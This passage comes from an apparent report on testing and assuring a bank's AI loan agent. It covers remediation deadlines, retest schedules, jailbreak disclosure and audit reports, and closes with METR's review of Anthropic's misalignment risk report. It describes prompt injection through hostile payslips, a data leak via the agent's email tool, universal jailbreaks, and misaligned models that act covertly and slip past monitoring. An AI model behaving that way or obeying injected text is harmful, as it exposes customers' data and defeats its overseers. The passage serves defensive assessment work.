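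On 12 June 2026, after a disputed jailbreak, the US government applied export controls to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended both models for all users because it couldn't check nationality in real time. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and users regained access the next day. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* explains that Anthropic had trained a new filter to block that kind of request. The filter also rejected harmless programming tasks more often, and a retest should measure this side effect.

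Politics may have played a part in the government's decision to lift the controls, so the decision is not strong evidence that the filter worked. Bove (2026) calls the outcome a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. An outside test followed on 29 July, when FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each of four models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 below an estimated $14,000, and costs varied more than a hundredfold among the models.

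This is good evidence about Fable 5's safeguards as a whole in July, but weaker evidence that the jailbreak behind the ban was fixed. That jailbreak was reportedly narrow, and a model that resists universal jailbreaks can still be vulnerable to a narrow one. A direct retest would have used new variants of the reported attack.

### Deadlines in existing schemes

HITRUST requires organisations to test their AI systems for specific threats and to take "appropriate risk treatment measures" based on the results. An assessor can check a sample of security reports for evidence of this. The requirement doesn't set deadlines based on severity, so a vendor that took six months to fix a serious fault could still meet it.

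The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) tells auditors to check that companies retest repaired models, under adversarial conditions "where applicable", and that they made the repair at the right level, for example by retraining the model, correcting the data or restricting access. The Alliance's control on remediation schedules calls for planned and emergency responses according to risk, but lets the company set the number of days. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) tells auditors to check whether vendors must provide evidence that they resolved an issue, and whether the customer formally accepts the risk when a repair is delayed.

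Under FedRAMP's older system, described in its *Plan of Action and Milestones (POA&M)*, a provider tracked each risk in a plan of action, and an outside assessor confirmed at the annual assessment that items marked closed were in fact closed. New rules become mandatory on 7 December 2026, with a grace period until 7 March 2027. FedRAMP (2026) brought the mandatory date forward from June 2027 in response to CISA's directive. The directive's shortest deadline is three days, according to HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive*.

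| Scheme | Deadlines by severity | When the clock starts | What meets the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| HITRUST | None | Not specified | Treatment that the organisation considers necessary |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Set by the company according to risk | Set by the company | Set by the company; auditors look for a retest |
| FedRAMP's older plan | Critical and high: 30 days; moderate: 90; low: 180 | Discovery | Remediation |
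| FedRAMP's new rules, Class B | 4, 8, 32 or 96 days, from the highest impact rating down | End of the provider's evaluation | Reducing the impact to a lower rating |
| FedRAMP's new rules, Class D | 12 hours, or 2, 8 or 24 days | The same | The same |

The deadlines shown for the new rules apply to flaws that attackers can probably exploit and can reach over the internet. Providers have longer to fix other flaws, up to 192 days. These deadlines are recommendations, but providers must report overdue flaws and explain the delay. If a provider does not or will not fully mitigate or remediate a flaw within 192 days, it must list the flaw as an "accepted vulnerability" and give its reasons.

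FedRAMP's rules apply to cloud services for US agencies, but the bank could copy them in its contract. They suit AI because they reward quick partial measures. Retraining a model may take months, but the bank needed less than a day to put a loan officer between the agent and its mailbox. A contract could set one deadline for containing the harm and a later one for a lasting fix.

FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026) treats a flaw as reachable over the internet if data from the internet can trigger it, even in a system behind a firewall. A flaw triggered by a hostile payslip would therefore count. But once the provider filters out the triggering data, the flaw no longer counts as reachable, and the Class B deadline for the second-highest rating grows from 8 days to 32. That makes sense for an ordinary database attack that a strict input check can stop, but it is risky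 for prompt injection because an adaptive attacker may still get past the filter. The bank could require a successful retest before a filter extends any deadline.

Under the older plan, a provider whose repair depended on a supplier had to keep the item open, ask the supplier about progress at least once a month, and reduce a high risk to a moderate one by other means within 30 days. The loan agent's vendor could follow the same rule while it waits for the model company's repair.

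### How much to tell customers

Customers need proof that a flaw has been fixed, but a full report may contain a working attack. FedRAMP requires providers to give customers enough information to make decisions about risk, and forbids them from irresponsibly disclosing details that would probably lead to exploitation. Its monthly reports cover facts that a provider can give without the text of an attack: when and how it found each flaw, the flaw's past and current impact ratings, the next planned improvement and the final outcome.

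In the payslip example, the vendor could tell all its customers that hidden text in uploaded documents had exposed account data, and name the affected and repaired versions. It could add that the original tester made 300 new attempts and found no further leaks, but that six attempts still changed an income figure. It could also report how many genuine payslips the agent rejected before and after the repair. Customers could then decide whether to keep using the agent, and a fraudster would learn little about how to write the hidden text.

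The case for withholding exact attacks on AI is stronger than the case for withholding details of an ordinary software flaw that everyone has patched, because a variant of a published jailbreak may still work after the fix. This does not justify withholding dates, severity ratings or success rates.

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that developers have too much control over this information. Developers grade the severity of reported jailbreaks themselves, often by unpublished criteria, and set the timetable for repairs alone. OpenAI and Anthropic require non-disclosure agreements in their reward programmes for reporting jailbreaks related to chemical, biological and similar weapons, and Anthropic's agreement covers even resolved findings. But Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 lets anyone report one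 without such an agreement and publish after coordinating the timing with the company.

Some reports may get no substantive response. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI, with evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Google objects that disclosure programmes are not the right solution for jailbreaks, because repairs need long-term work across several disciplines. Even if some repairs do need such work, a developer can still acknowledge a report, rate it and say when it expects to act.

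Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose published severity criteria, secrecy for a limited period, and an independent organisation that would grade reports and publish how long each developer takes to fix the problems reported. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which could benefit from more outside testing, but the proposal follows a model that software security has used since 1988. Published repair times would be especially useful to buyers if they came with retest results. Without those results, a developer could shorten its repair times by blocking only the reported inputs and closing the findings.

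Secrecy can also leave other products exposed, because attacks often work on several models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that confidentiality agreements may prevent a researcher from telling the other developers. FLARE-AI, described in MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, is meant to send one report to every affected developer, though delivery is not yet fully active. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* recommends standard flaw reports and legal protection for the people who submit them.

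A bank that needs more than a summary could ask for its own tester to read the full report under a confidentiality agreement with an end date. The tester could then try new variants on the bank's copy of the agent and tell the bank only the results.

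## How often to test at each level of risk

A successful retest shows that the vendor fixed one fault in one version of the loan agent. The bank also has to decide when to test the whole agent again. A new test can be due on a scheduled date, after a change to the system, or after an outside event, such as a newly published attack.

| Trigger | Example at the bank | What it catches | What it misses |
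|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | A test every March | Faults that nobody noticed or reported, whatever their cause | Faults that appear just after a test, until the next one |
| Change to the system | The vendor connects the agent to the payment system | Faults that the change introduced, before customers are exposed to them | Changes that nobody reports, and new attacks on an unchanged system |
| Outside event | Researchers publish an attack that works on several models | Old weaknesses that people have only now learned to exploit | Attacks that criminals keep to themselves |

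A yearly test doesn't depend on anyone noticing a change, and the bank can budget for it in advance. But if the bank tests in March and the vendor switches models in April, a new weakness can last eleven months. Even with quarterly tests, a vendor that always used the newest Opus model could have switched between two tests, because Anthropic published its system card for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and released Opus 5.5 in September.

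Outside events matter because a system can become less safe without changing. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, a family of nearly identical attacks worked on nine models, and a bank using any of them would have had good reason to try those attacks at once. Cyber Risk Institute's *Response to Consultation* argues that advanced AI makes it easier to become an attacker and leaves less time to fix weaknesses. The bank can usually respond to a published attack by trying it and a few variants within days, without bringing the full test forward, but someone has to be responsible for following the news.

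### Which changes call for a new test

AIUC's submission to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system, proposed defining a "material change" as any change that could reasonably alter a system's risk, the effectiveness of a safeguard or the conclusion of an earlier assessment. AIUC's examples include new models, standing instructions, data sources, tools, permissions and memory. They also include serving more customers or a new line of business, which a vendor might overlook because the code stays the same.

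AIUC generally prefers retesting only the affected parts, provided the organisation can show that the rest is unaffected. Otherwise, a vendor that releases a new version every week would need 52 full tests a year. For the loan agent, the bank might match changes to tests like this:

| Change | What to retest |
|---|---|
| New version of the language model | Every manipulation scenario, and how the agent handles honest payslips |
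| Reworded standing instructions | Direct and indirect prompt injection |
| New tool, such as payments | The tool's limits, and every route by which an applicant's text could trigger it |
| New source of documents | Injection and poisoning through that source |
| Fine-tuning on past applications | Membership inference and extraction, then the manipulation scenarios |
| New type of customer or loan | Whether the old scenarios still cover the most harmful mistakes |

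A new language model needs the broadest retest. It may answer any request differently from the old one, so nobody can rule out an effect on any part of the system. When only the email tool changes, an engineer can often show that the account lookup is unaffected.

AIUC uses the term "operating envelope" for the tasks, users, data, tools and limits within which an organisation has approved a system. A change that takes the system outside this envelope calls for more than a test. If the bank approved the agent to draft assessments and now wants it to decide small loans alone, AIUC would have the bank revisit its decision to deploy the agent.

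The July 2026 text of AIUC-1, which AIUC attached to its submission, requires companies to list the changes that need formal approval. Suggested examples include a different model, a material change to the standing instructions, an added or removed safeguard, and a 10% shift in evaluation results. Companies must test these changes internally before deploying them. Between the regular outside tests, a customer therefore relies largely on the company's own testing.

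An overall threshold of 10% could miss a serious fault. The agent's accuracy on ordinary applications might stay at 94% while the success rate of injection attacks rises from 1% to 8%. A vendor should therefore track each kind of attack separately.

Small changes can also add up. Suppose the vendor rewords the standing instructions every month, and each edit raises the attack success rate by half a percentage point. If the vendor orders a new test only when a single edit adds a full point, the rate can rise from 1% to 7% in a year without a new test. Comparing each release with the last fully tested version would reveal the increase after two months.

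### When a supplier changes the model without notice

A change trigger fails if nobody tells the bank about the change. The vendor's software may request a model by a general name, which the model company can redirect to a newer version. The model company may also adjust the filters around the model. Neither change would alter the vendor's own code.

The bank can require advance notice of changes in its contract with the vendor, which would need the same promise from the model company. The vendor can also use a dated version that the model company has agreed not to change. This keeps the model the same between tests, but the vendor may miss security improvements, and the model company will eventually retire the version. The agreement also may not cover the filters.

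As a backup, the vendor can run a fixed set of test prompts every day and watch for a change in the failure rate. Suppose the agent normally fails 2% of 200 test prompts, or four a day, and the vendor investigates whenever it fails ten or more. If the daily results vary only by chance, this produces about three false alarms a year. If an unannounced update raises the true failure rate to 6%, the vendor has about a 76% chance of noticing on the first day and about a 94% chance by the second.

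A fixed test set misses new kinds of attack, so scheduled tests with fresh attacks are still necessary, even if the vendor promises to announce every update.

### Published intervals

Some of the intervals below come from schemes written for AI, and others come from older security rules. PCI DSS is the payment card industry's security standard. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial institutions to test their technology. Selected institutions must also undergo threat-led tests, in which testers use the methods of likely attackers on live systems.

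| Scheme | What happens, and how often | Written for AI? | Does the interval vary with risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | Technical tests at least every three months; certificate lasts twelve months | Yes | No |
| Cloud Security Alliance's AI controls | Independent assessment at least yearly | Yes | No |
| HITRUST | Certificate lasts one or two years; the two-year type has an interim check | AI add-on only | It depends on the type of assessment |
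| ISO/IEC 42001 | Surveillance audit yearly; recertification every three years | Yes | No |
| EU AI Act, notified bodies' certificates | Renewal within four years for Annex III systems, or five for regulated products; new assessment after a substantial modification | Yes | It depends on the legal category |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Bias audit no more than one year old | Yes | No |
| PCI DSS | Penetration test yearly and after significant changes; vulnerability scans every three months | No | Mostly not |
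| DORA | Yearly tests of systems that support critical functions; threat-led test at least every three years for selected institutions | No | Yes; supervisors can change the threat-led interval |
| EU Code of Practice | Full risk assessment before release; updated report at least every six months for a developer's most capable models, with exceptions | Yes | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | Report with each new or substantially modified frontier model; framework review yearly | Yes | The main duties apply only to large frontier developers |
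| Anthropic's policy | System card with each new model; Risk Report every three to six months | Yes | Partly |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 version | Tests before deploying covered models; no fixed number of months | Yes | Yes, by capability |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 version | Regular tests; no fixed number of months | Yes | Yes, by capability |

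The intervals are not directly comparable because they apply to different activities. An ISO surveillance audit mostly checks whether the management system still works, while a DORA threat-led test includes at least twelve weeks of active attacks. A bank that had a threat-led test every three years could learn more about its defences than one that passed three annual audits of its management system.

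The Cloud Security Alliance's yearly assessment applies to both the vendor and the bank, as an AI customer. But its *Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers* call for adversarial testing only "where applicable". A vendor could complete an assessment every year without anyone attacking the agent, if the assessor accepted that such a test did not apply.

AIUC-1 has the clearest schedule for repeated outside tests of AI agents. It requires most of these tests, including one for risks the company has identified itself, at least every three months. For adversarial testing, which includes prompt injection, the three-month limit appears only in the more detailed controls, in a list of things the company "should" do. According to CompliancePoint, the certificate remains valid for its twelve months only if the technical testing continues at least quarterly. A buyer should therefore ask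 for the dates of both the latest test and the certificate.

PCI DSS and DORA combine different kinds of test at different intervals. Under PCI DSS, a company scans for known vulnerabilities four times a year and has people attempt to break in once a year. DORA combines yearly testing with the much larger threat-led exercise. The bank's agent could fall under PCI DSS if it handles card data, or under DORA if it supports a critical function, but neither regime sets a testing interval specifically for prompt injection or model changes.

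### Schedules for frontier models

Frontier developers have moved away from testing every model at a fixed interval. Anthropic (2023) committed to evaluations every three months in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a framework for managing catastrophic risks. In October 2024, it disclosed that it had finished its most recent evaluations three days late, and it extended the interval to six months. Anthropic said that the extra days had improved the evaluations and that a longer interval would avoid rushed work.

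Anthropic also admitted that some of its evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. This supports its concern about quality, because a rushed test can make a dangerous model look harmless. But a company that has just missed a deadline also benefits from a looser one, and Anthropic could have hired more evaluators instead.

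Version 3.0 of the policy replaced this arrangement in February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes the new commitment to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. A Risk Report assesses the risk across Anthropic's deployed models, so a new report does not prove that anyone has run new attacks on each of them. In May, Anthropic refined how it handles risks from individual models between reports. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July and was the fourth revision since February. A contract that relies on a developer's policy should therefore specify the version.

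Some developers have scheduled tests by how much their models have grown instead of by the calendar. In its 2024 framework, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models every time computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, had grown sixfold, and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. This is sensible for a model still in training, which may change greatly in one month and hardly at all in the next.

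Such a schedule needs a safety margin. Suppose a model's score on a test of dangerous skills rises by five points a month, and the developer considers a score of 60 unacceptable. The developer needs to act at 45 if it tests every three months, and at 30 if it tests every six months. If progress speeds up, the margin may be too small. Anthropic's earlier policy included a margin for a sixfold increase in scale, but in 2024 the company reported that it could not predict that far ahead with confidence.

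State laws leave most of the testing schedule to developers. New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 both call for a yearly review of the developer's safety plan. SB 53 also requires large frontier developers to send the state a summary of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. Developers could report new tests in these summaries, but the law does not set how often they must test.

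### How financial supervisors adjust testing to risk

Financial supervisors increasingly expect banks to test riskier AI systems more often, but they let each bank set the interval. A Reserve Bank of India committee on responsible AI made one of the most direct recommendations. According to Lexplosion's *RBI’s move toward ethical and responsible AI in financial sector*, the committee advised that the scope and frequency of red teaming should be proportionate to a system's assessed risk and potential impact. It also recommended considering additional trigger-based red teaming as threats evolve.

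The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority has a similar rule for models in general. Banks sort models into tiers by importance and complexity, and revalidate those in higher tiers more often. Validation mainly checks whether a model works as intended, so a bank would have to add adversarial tests to it.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore issued AI guidelines for all financial institutions on 7 October 2026. Institutions should apply them in proportion to risk and may phase them in, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). The November 2025 draft proposed judging each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and how far the institution relies on it. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* lists October 2027 as the start date for oversight and risk management, and October 2028 for controls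 over an AI system's life cycle. Testing presumably belongs to the second group, so a bank that waited for the deadline could put off much of its testing for two years.

The FSB (2026) consulted in June on twelve sound practices, which it describes as a menu for institutions to apply. According to AIUC, the FSB's report already calls for reassessments at regular intervals and after particular events, and for closer assessment of systems that change dynamically. AIUC advises the FSB against universal numerical thresholds and suggests considering factors such as a system's autonomy, authority over transactions and access to sensitive data, and whether people can reverse its actions.

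For the loan agent, these criteria point to four practical questions:

- **How severe would the harm be?** Leaking an account history is worse than misspelling an applicant's name, partly because nobody can undo the leak.
- **How much can the agent do alone?** A loan officer might notice a false income in a draft. Nobody would notice in time if the agent paid out the loan immediately.
- **How much untrusted text does it read?** Any applicant can upload a payslip, whereas only bank staff can edit the lending rules.
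- **How often does it change?** A quarterly test covers one release if the vendor updates the agent every three months, and only one in thirteen if it updates the agent every week.

The supervisors' criteria barely cover untrusted text, which deserves more weight for language models. An internal assistant that reads only the bank's own manuals may be as complex as the loan agent, but an outsider has far fewer ways to attack it.

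### What a shorter interval can achieve

Engineers who maintain safety equipment face a similar question. A jammed emergency valve looks normal until somebody tests it or an emergency occurs. In functional safety, the engineering field that deals with such equipment, a standard approximation gives the share of time that the equipment is out of action without anyone knowing:

average unavailability ≈ λT/2

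Here λ is the number of undetected faults that arise per year, and T is the time between tests in years. A fault that appears at a random moment lasts on average half the interval, or T/2, before the next test finds it, so the share of the year during which the equipment has a hidden fault is λ × T/2.

Suppose the loan agent's safeguards develop 0.2 undetected faults a year, or one every five years. This figure is only an example, and a system that changes every week could easily develop more.

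| Time between tests | Average unavailability | Days a year |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 10% | 37 |
| Six months | 5% | 18 |
| Three months | 2.5% | 9 |
| One month | 0.8% | 3 |

The approximation is accurate when λT is small. With yearly tests, the exact result is about 9.4% instead of 10%.

The formula ignores the time needed for repairs. If the vendor takes 60 days to fix each fault and the agent stays in use meanwhile, the delay adds about 3.3 percentage points (0.2 × 60/365), however often the bank tests. That is more than the 2.5% from waiting for the next quarterly test. A bank in this position would gain more by requiring faster repairs or suspending the affected tool than by testing every month.

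### Why attackers break the formula

Unlike a fire, an attacker may look for the moment when a safeguard stops working. The agent might be vulnerable only 2.5% of the time on average, but a fraudster who tries a payslip every week has far more than a 2.5% chance of benefiting.

With quarterly tests, a fault lasts up to 13 weeks. If the fraudster tries once a week and any attempt succeeds while the fault is present, the fraudster finds about 96% of faults before the bank does. With yearly tests, the figure is about 99%. Testing quarterly instead of yearly therefore barely reduces the number of faults this fraudster exploits, but it cuts the average time available for exploiting them from about six months to about six weeks. This helps a lot if each extra week exposes more accounts, but little if one successful attack is enough to steal the whole customer database.

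The formula also assumes that faults arrive at random times. But many faults in AI systems arrive with a release, and a newly published attack can expose old weaknesses in many products on the same day. If the vendor tests the old version just before a release, faults in the new version could last almost a full test interval. Testing the new version before its release could catch them before any customer is exposed. Moving the test by a week may therefore help more than adding a second test.

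Finally, the formula assumes that every test finds every fault. Mechanical tests can come close because an engineer can often fully open and close the valve. But nobody can test an AI system on every possible payslip, so some weaknesses may go undetected through repeated tests.

### Frequent shallow tests and rare deep ones

A team with a fixed budget may have to choose between a quick automated test every quarter and a thorough human-led test once a year. To compare them, suppose again that the agent develops 0.2 faults a year and that the bank replaces it after three years. The quick test can find 60% of faults, and the thorough test can find 95%, including all those the quick test can find. A fault that no test can find remains for 18 months on average, until the bank replaces the agent.

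| Schedule | Average unavailability |
|---|---|
| Shallow test every quarter | 13.5% |
| Shallow test every month | 12.5% |
| Deep test every year | 11% |
| Deep test every year and shallow test every quarter | 6.5% |

Tripling the number of shallow tests reduces the total by only one percentage point, because the tests keep missing the same 40% of faults. Those faults alone account for 12% (0.4 × 0.2 × 1.5). The combined schedule works much better because the shallow tests find the easy faults quickly, and the deep test finds most of the others.

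The benefit of frequent shallow tests depends heavily on whether the attacks change. Suppose each quarterly test has an independent 60% chance of finding any given fault, perhaps because the testers use new attacks each time. A fault then lasts about three and a half months on average, and unavailability drops from 13.5% to about 6%.

Developers already mix the two approaches. OpenAI's 2025 framework combines automated evaluations, which the company can run often, with slower "deep dives" that may include human red teaming. Microsoft's *Artificial Intelligence Security*, part of a security benchmark for cloud customers, includes a control called "Perform continuous AI Red Teaming".

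"Continuous" testing usually means that a program attacks the system every night or after every code change. If an attack works 0.5% of the time and attempts are independent, 50 attempts in one night have about a 22% chance of succeeding at least once, and 350 attempts over a week have about an 83% chance. Nightly tests can also reveal an unannounced model update long before the next quarterly test.

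Continuous testing still needs people to choose the scenarios and investigate the alarms. Neglecting the findings would cancel out much of the benefit of testing every night. A buyer who sees "continuous red teaming" in a contract should ask how often the attacks change, how many attempts each run includes, and when a person last reviewed the scenarios.

### A possible schedule for the bank

The bank could combine the three triggers with its answers to the four questions about risk. The intervals below are a judgement, not a published standard.

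| Kind of test | Assistant that reads only internal manuals | Loan agent that drafts for an officer | Agent that approves loans and pays them out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed test prompts | At each release | Daily | Daily |
| Automated attacks that adapt | Yearly | Monthly and at each release | Weekly and at each release |
| Expert test of the whole system | When its tools or users change | Yearly and after a change of model | Every six months, and before any change of model or new power |
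| Response to a relevant published attack | Test at the next release | Test within a week | Test within two days, or suspend payments |

The agent that pays out loans needs the fastest response because its mistakes are hard to reverse. It also needs the expert test before a change takes effect, since one successful attack on the new version could be costly. For the agent that only drafts, the officer's review gives the bank more time, provided the officer checks the income against other documents.

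A vendor that releases software every day would find it impractical to run every automated attack on each release. It could run a short set on small changes and the full set on material ones. When a system gains new powers, the bank should also move it to a stricter column immediately, without waiting for a yearly risk review.

### Do shorter intervals reduce harm?

The published reasons for these intervals are mostly based on judgement. AIUC's submission has no data comparing harm under quarterly and yearly testing. Anthropic cited the quality of its tests, not a measured effect on incidents, when it moved from three months to six. The λT/2 example cannot establish the right interval either, because its result depends on an assumed fault rate.

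As with HITRUST's breach figures, a simple comparison of companies could mislead, because those that test every quarter may just be more careful. They might also report more incidents because they look harder for them.

A trial that randomly assigned similar systems to different testing intervals would avoid these problems, but it would have to be large. If 5% of systems tested yearly had a serious incident each year, and quarterly testing halved this to 2.5%, researchers would need about 900 systems in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An insurer or large cloud provider might have enough customers to run one.

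The bank can learn from its own findings by recording when each fault first appeared, as far as the logs and old versions allow. If eight of ten faults first appeared in a release, the bank should put more effort into testing before releases. If most appeared between releases and remained for months, more frequent scheduled tests would probably help. If the quarterly tests find nothing while a yearly expert test keeps finding old faults, the bank should improve the attacks in the quarterly tests rather than run them more often.

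## How far a buyer can rely on someone else's report

Between its own tests, the bank has to rely on other people's reports about the loan agent. Suppose that in December 2026 the vendor sends it a clean SOC 2 Type II report and a letter from a firm that attacked the agent in May, when it still ran on an earlier language model. Both documents are genuine, and the vendor's sales team presents them as proof that the agent is secure.

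### Reading the two documents

The Center for Democracy and Technology (2025), a US technology and civil liberties non-profit, recommends that auditors disclose their methods, their assumptions and the version of the system they examined. The bank also needs to know the period covered, the exclusions and exceptions, the controls it must supply itself, and what has changed since.

| What to look for | SOC 2 Type II report | Red-team letter |
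|---|---|---|
| Version | The vendor's service, including the agent; no model version | The agent's May release, on the earlier model |
| Period | 1 October 2025 to 30 September 2026 | Two weeks in May |
| Exclusions | The model company and the cloud host | The email tool |
| Exceptions or findings | Two of 25 sampled changes had no approval | One medium-severity finding, marked "resolved" |
| Controls the bank must supply | Closing the accounts of departing loan officers | None listed |
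| Changes since | Two releases in November | A new model in September, then the two releases |

A report can give a clean opinion and still list exceptions. The auditor may decide that the vendor met the criterion overall and list the two lapses among the detailed test results, which a hurried reader will skip. If the vendor made 400 changes that year and the sample was typical, about 32 had no approval, though the 95% upper bound is 90. The bank should find out whether either of the two unapproved changes altered the agent's standing instructions.

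The audit period ended before the November releases. Vendors often cover such a gap with a bridge letter, in which management states that the controls have not changed materially since the period ended. No auditor checks this statement. The letter may be enough for two or three months, but by next summer the bank would need a new report.

The red-team letter has more serious gaps. The testers never attacked the current model, and their scope left out the email tool, through which the agent leaked an account history in November. The letter still has some value. If the file converter has barely changed since May, the results for it may still hold, and the full report behind the letter would give the next testers a list of attacks that nearly worked.

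### What to accept, test and demand

The bank can now decide, question by question, how far the documents take it.

| Question | What the bank may accept | What it must check itself | What it should demand by contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the vendor limit its staff's access to customer data? | The SOC 2 report, for the year to September | That it closes its own leavers' accounts | A new report every year |
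| Does the vendor review changes to the agent? | That it usually does | Approvals for the two November releases | Notice of material changes, with the approval records |
| Does the agent obey hostile documents? | Nothing about the current model | Hostile and honest payslips, with the bank's own permissions | An outside test after each change of model, and the full results |
| Can the agent send data to a stranger? | Nothing, since the testers excluded the email tool | The email tool and the loan officer's approval screen | A test account and the right to attack it |
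| Did the vendor fix the November leak? | The original tester's signed retest | That it runs the repaired version, and a few new variants | Repair deadlines and a retest by an outsider |

Some of these checks cost money, and a rough calculation can help a buyer decide which are worth it. Let p be the chance that a serious fault remains, given everything the reports show. Let d be the chance that the test would find that fault, L the loss if nobody finds it, and C the cost of the test. The test is worth its cost if p × d × L is greater than C, assuming the fault is cheap to fix once somebody finds it.

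If a $60,000 test would find 80% of serious faults and a leak would cost $2 million, the test pays for itself whenever p, the chance that a serious fault exists, is above 3.75%. Nobody could honestly put the chance below that for a model that no outsider has attacked inside this agent. For an assistant that reads only internal manuals, the worst fault might cost $50,000, and the same test would lose money even if the bank were certain a fault existed.

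The calculation must include applicants' losses as well as the bank's. An applicant whom the agent wrongly turns down may lose a house, while the bank loses only the profit on one loan. A bank that counts only its own losses will therefore test too little.

### Responsibilities that stay with the bank

Financial regulators let banks buy testing from third parties but still hold the banks responsible. In joint guidance issued in June 2023, the US banking agencies stated that using a third party does not diminish a bank's duty to operate safely and obey the law. The EU's DORA likewise leaves a financial institution fully responsible for its obligations when a technology supplier does the work.

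Under more detailed EU rules that the Commission adopted in 2024, an institution may use certificates and audit reports for a technology service that supports a critical or important function, but it must not rely on them alone over time. It must check that they are up to date and cover the systems and controls it depends on, and it must keep a contractual right to do its own audits. If lending counts as a critical function at this bank, the vendor's two documents would not be enough even if both were current.

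The bank can therefore pay somebody else to attack the agent, but it still has to decide whether the agent is safe enough for its customers and act on what the testers find. An indemnity clause doesn't remove these duties, because it only entitles the bank to compensation after a loss, and a vendor with twenty employees probably can't pay $2 million.

IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies may face liability and regulatory exposure if the certifications they relied on turn out to be flawed.

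### The Delve allegations

Delve is a US start-up whose software helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports and similar documents. In March 2026 an anonymous writer, DeepDelver, accused it of faking them. In *Delve*, DeepDelver alleges that customers became "compliant" by clicking "save" on forms that Delve had already filled in, and that Delve in effect acted as the auditor by drafting assessments and tests in advance. According to IANS, the writer also accused the audit firms of rubber-stamping the results.

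Much of the alleged evidence comes from a leaked spreadsheet with links to hundreds of draft reports. *The Delve Scandal*, a post by the compliance vendor Captain Compliance, gives the most widely repeated figure, that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports used identical templates. It also reports that the drafts contained auditors' conclusions before customers had submitted any evidence. Oliver's *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* relays a second count by the anonymous writer, in which 321 of 322 public pages about customers' security listed the same controls.

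1 Smart Business Story's *The Delve Scandal* reports that Delve disputes the allegations and attributes the similarities to standard industry templates. It also names three customers, Wispr Flow, Lovable and 11x, that announced moves to rival platforms. Delve also lost its place at Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed it. TechDaily's *Controversy Surrounds Compliance Startup Delve* quotes a post by Delve's chief operating officer, Selin Kocalar, saying that Delve and Y Combinator "have parted ways".

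These departures are public, but they don't establish fraud. A customer may leave because its own buyers no longer trust the auditor named on the report. A finding of fraud would have to come from a court, or from the state boards that license accountants and can examine the auditors' files.

Delve's explanation is plausible for some of the evidence. Every SOC 2 report addresses the same criteria, so small software companies with similar cloud services could well have the same list of controls. Templates would not explain an auditor's conclusion written before the evidence existed. But the leaked reports were drafts, so the case depends on whether an auditor later tested the controls and changed the text.

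A bank would have had little chance of noticing the alleged pattern, because it took hundreds of reports to see that they matched. A single one would have looked normal. The bank can still check a few things cheaply:

- It can look up the audit firm's licence and telephone the firm to confirm that it issued the report.
- It can ask who chose the auditor and whether the conclusions came after the tests. Boulay's *Delve Allegations Raise Concerns for Automated Compliance* recommends both questions, though Boulay is an accounting firm that competes for this work.
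- It can compare the system description with the product it has seen in demonstrations.
- It can pick some controls at random and ask for the underlying records, such as the date and attendance list of a security exercise.

Spot checks work better than their size suggests. If a report falsely describes 20 of 100 controls, a buyer who asks for the records of five chosen at random has a 68% chance of finding at least one false entry, and a buyer who asks for ten has a 90% chance. Spot checks work less well if the vendor is willing to forge the records too.

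### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

A competent and honest assessor can also leave a reader with the wrong impression by agreeing with a conclusion while rejecting the reasons for it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. As support, Anthropic says the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly and very unlikely to have a severe and pervasive misalignment nobody has noticed. It also expects its safeguards to stop much of the harm from less pervasive misalignment.

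Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk as of July was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of alignment training and safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

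What a review shows about risk can depend heavily on which parts of the argument the reviewer accepts. Suppose a catastrophe can happen only if a model is capable of causing it, is badly misaligned and gets past the monitoring. If each of these has an independent 10% chance, the risk is 0.1%. But if a reviewer accepts only the capability figure and can't put a limit on the other two, the evidence shows only that the risk is at most 10%, even if the reviewer personally believes it is low.

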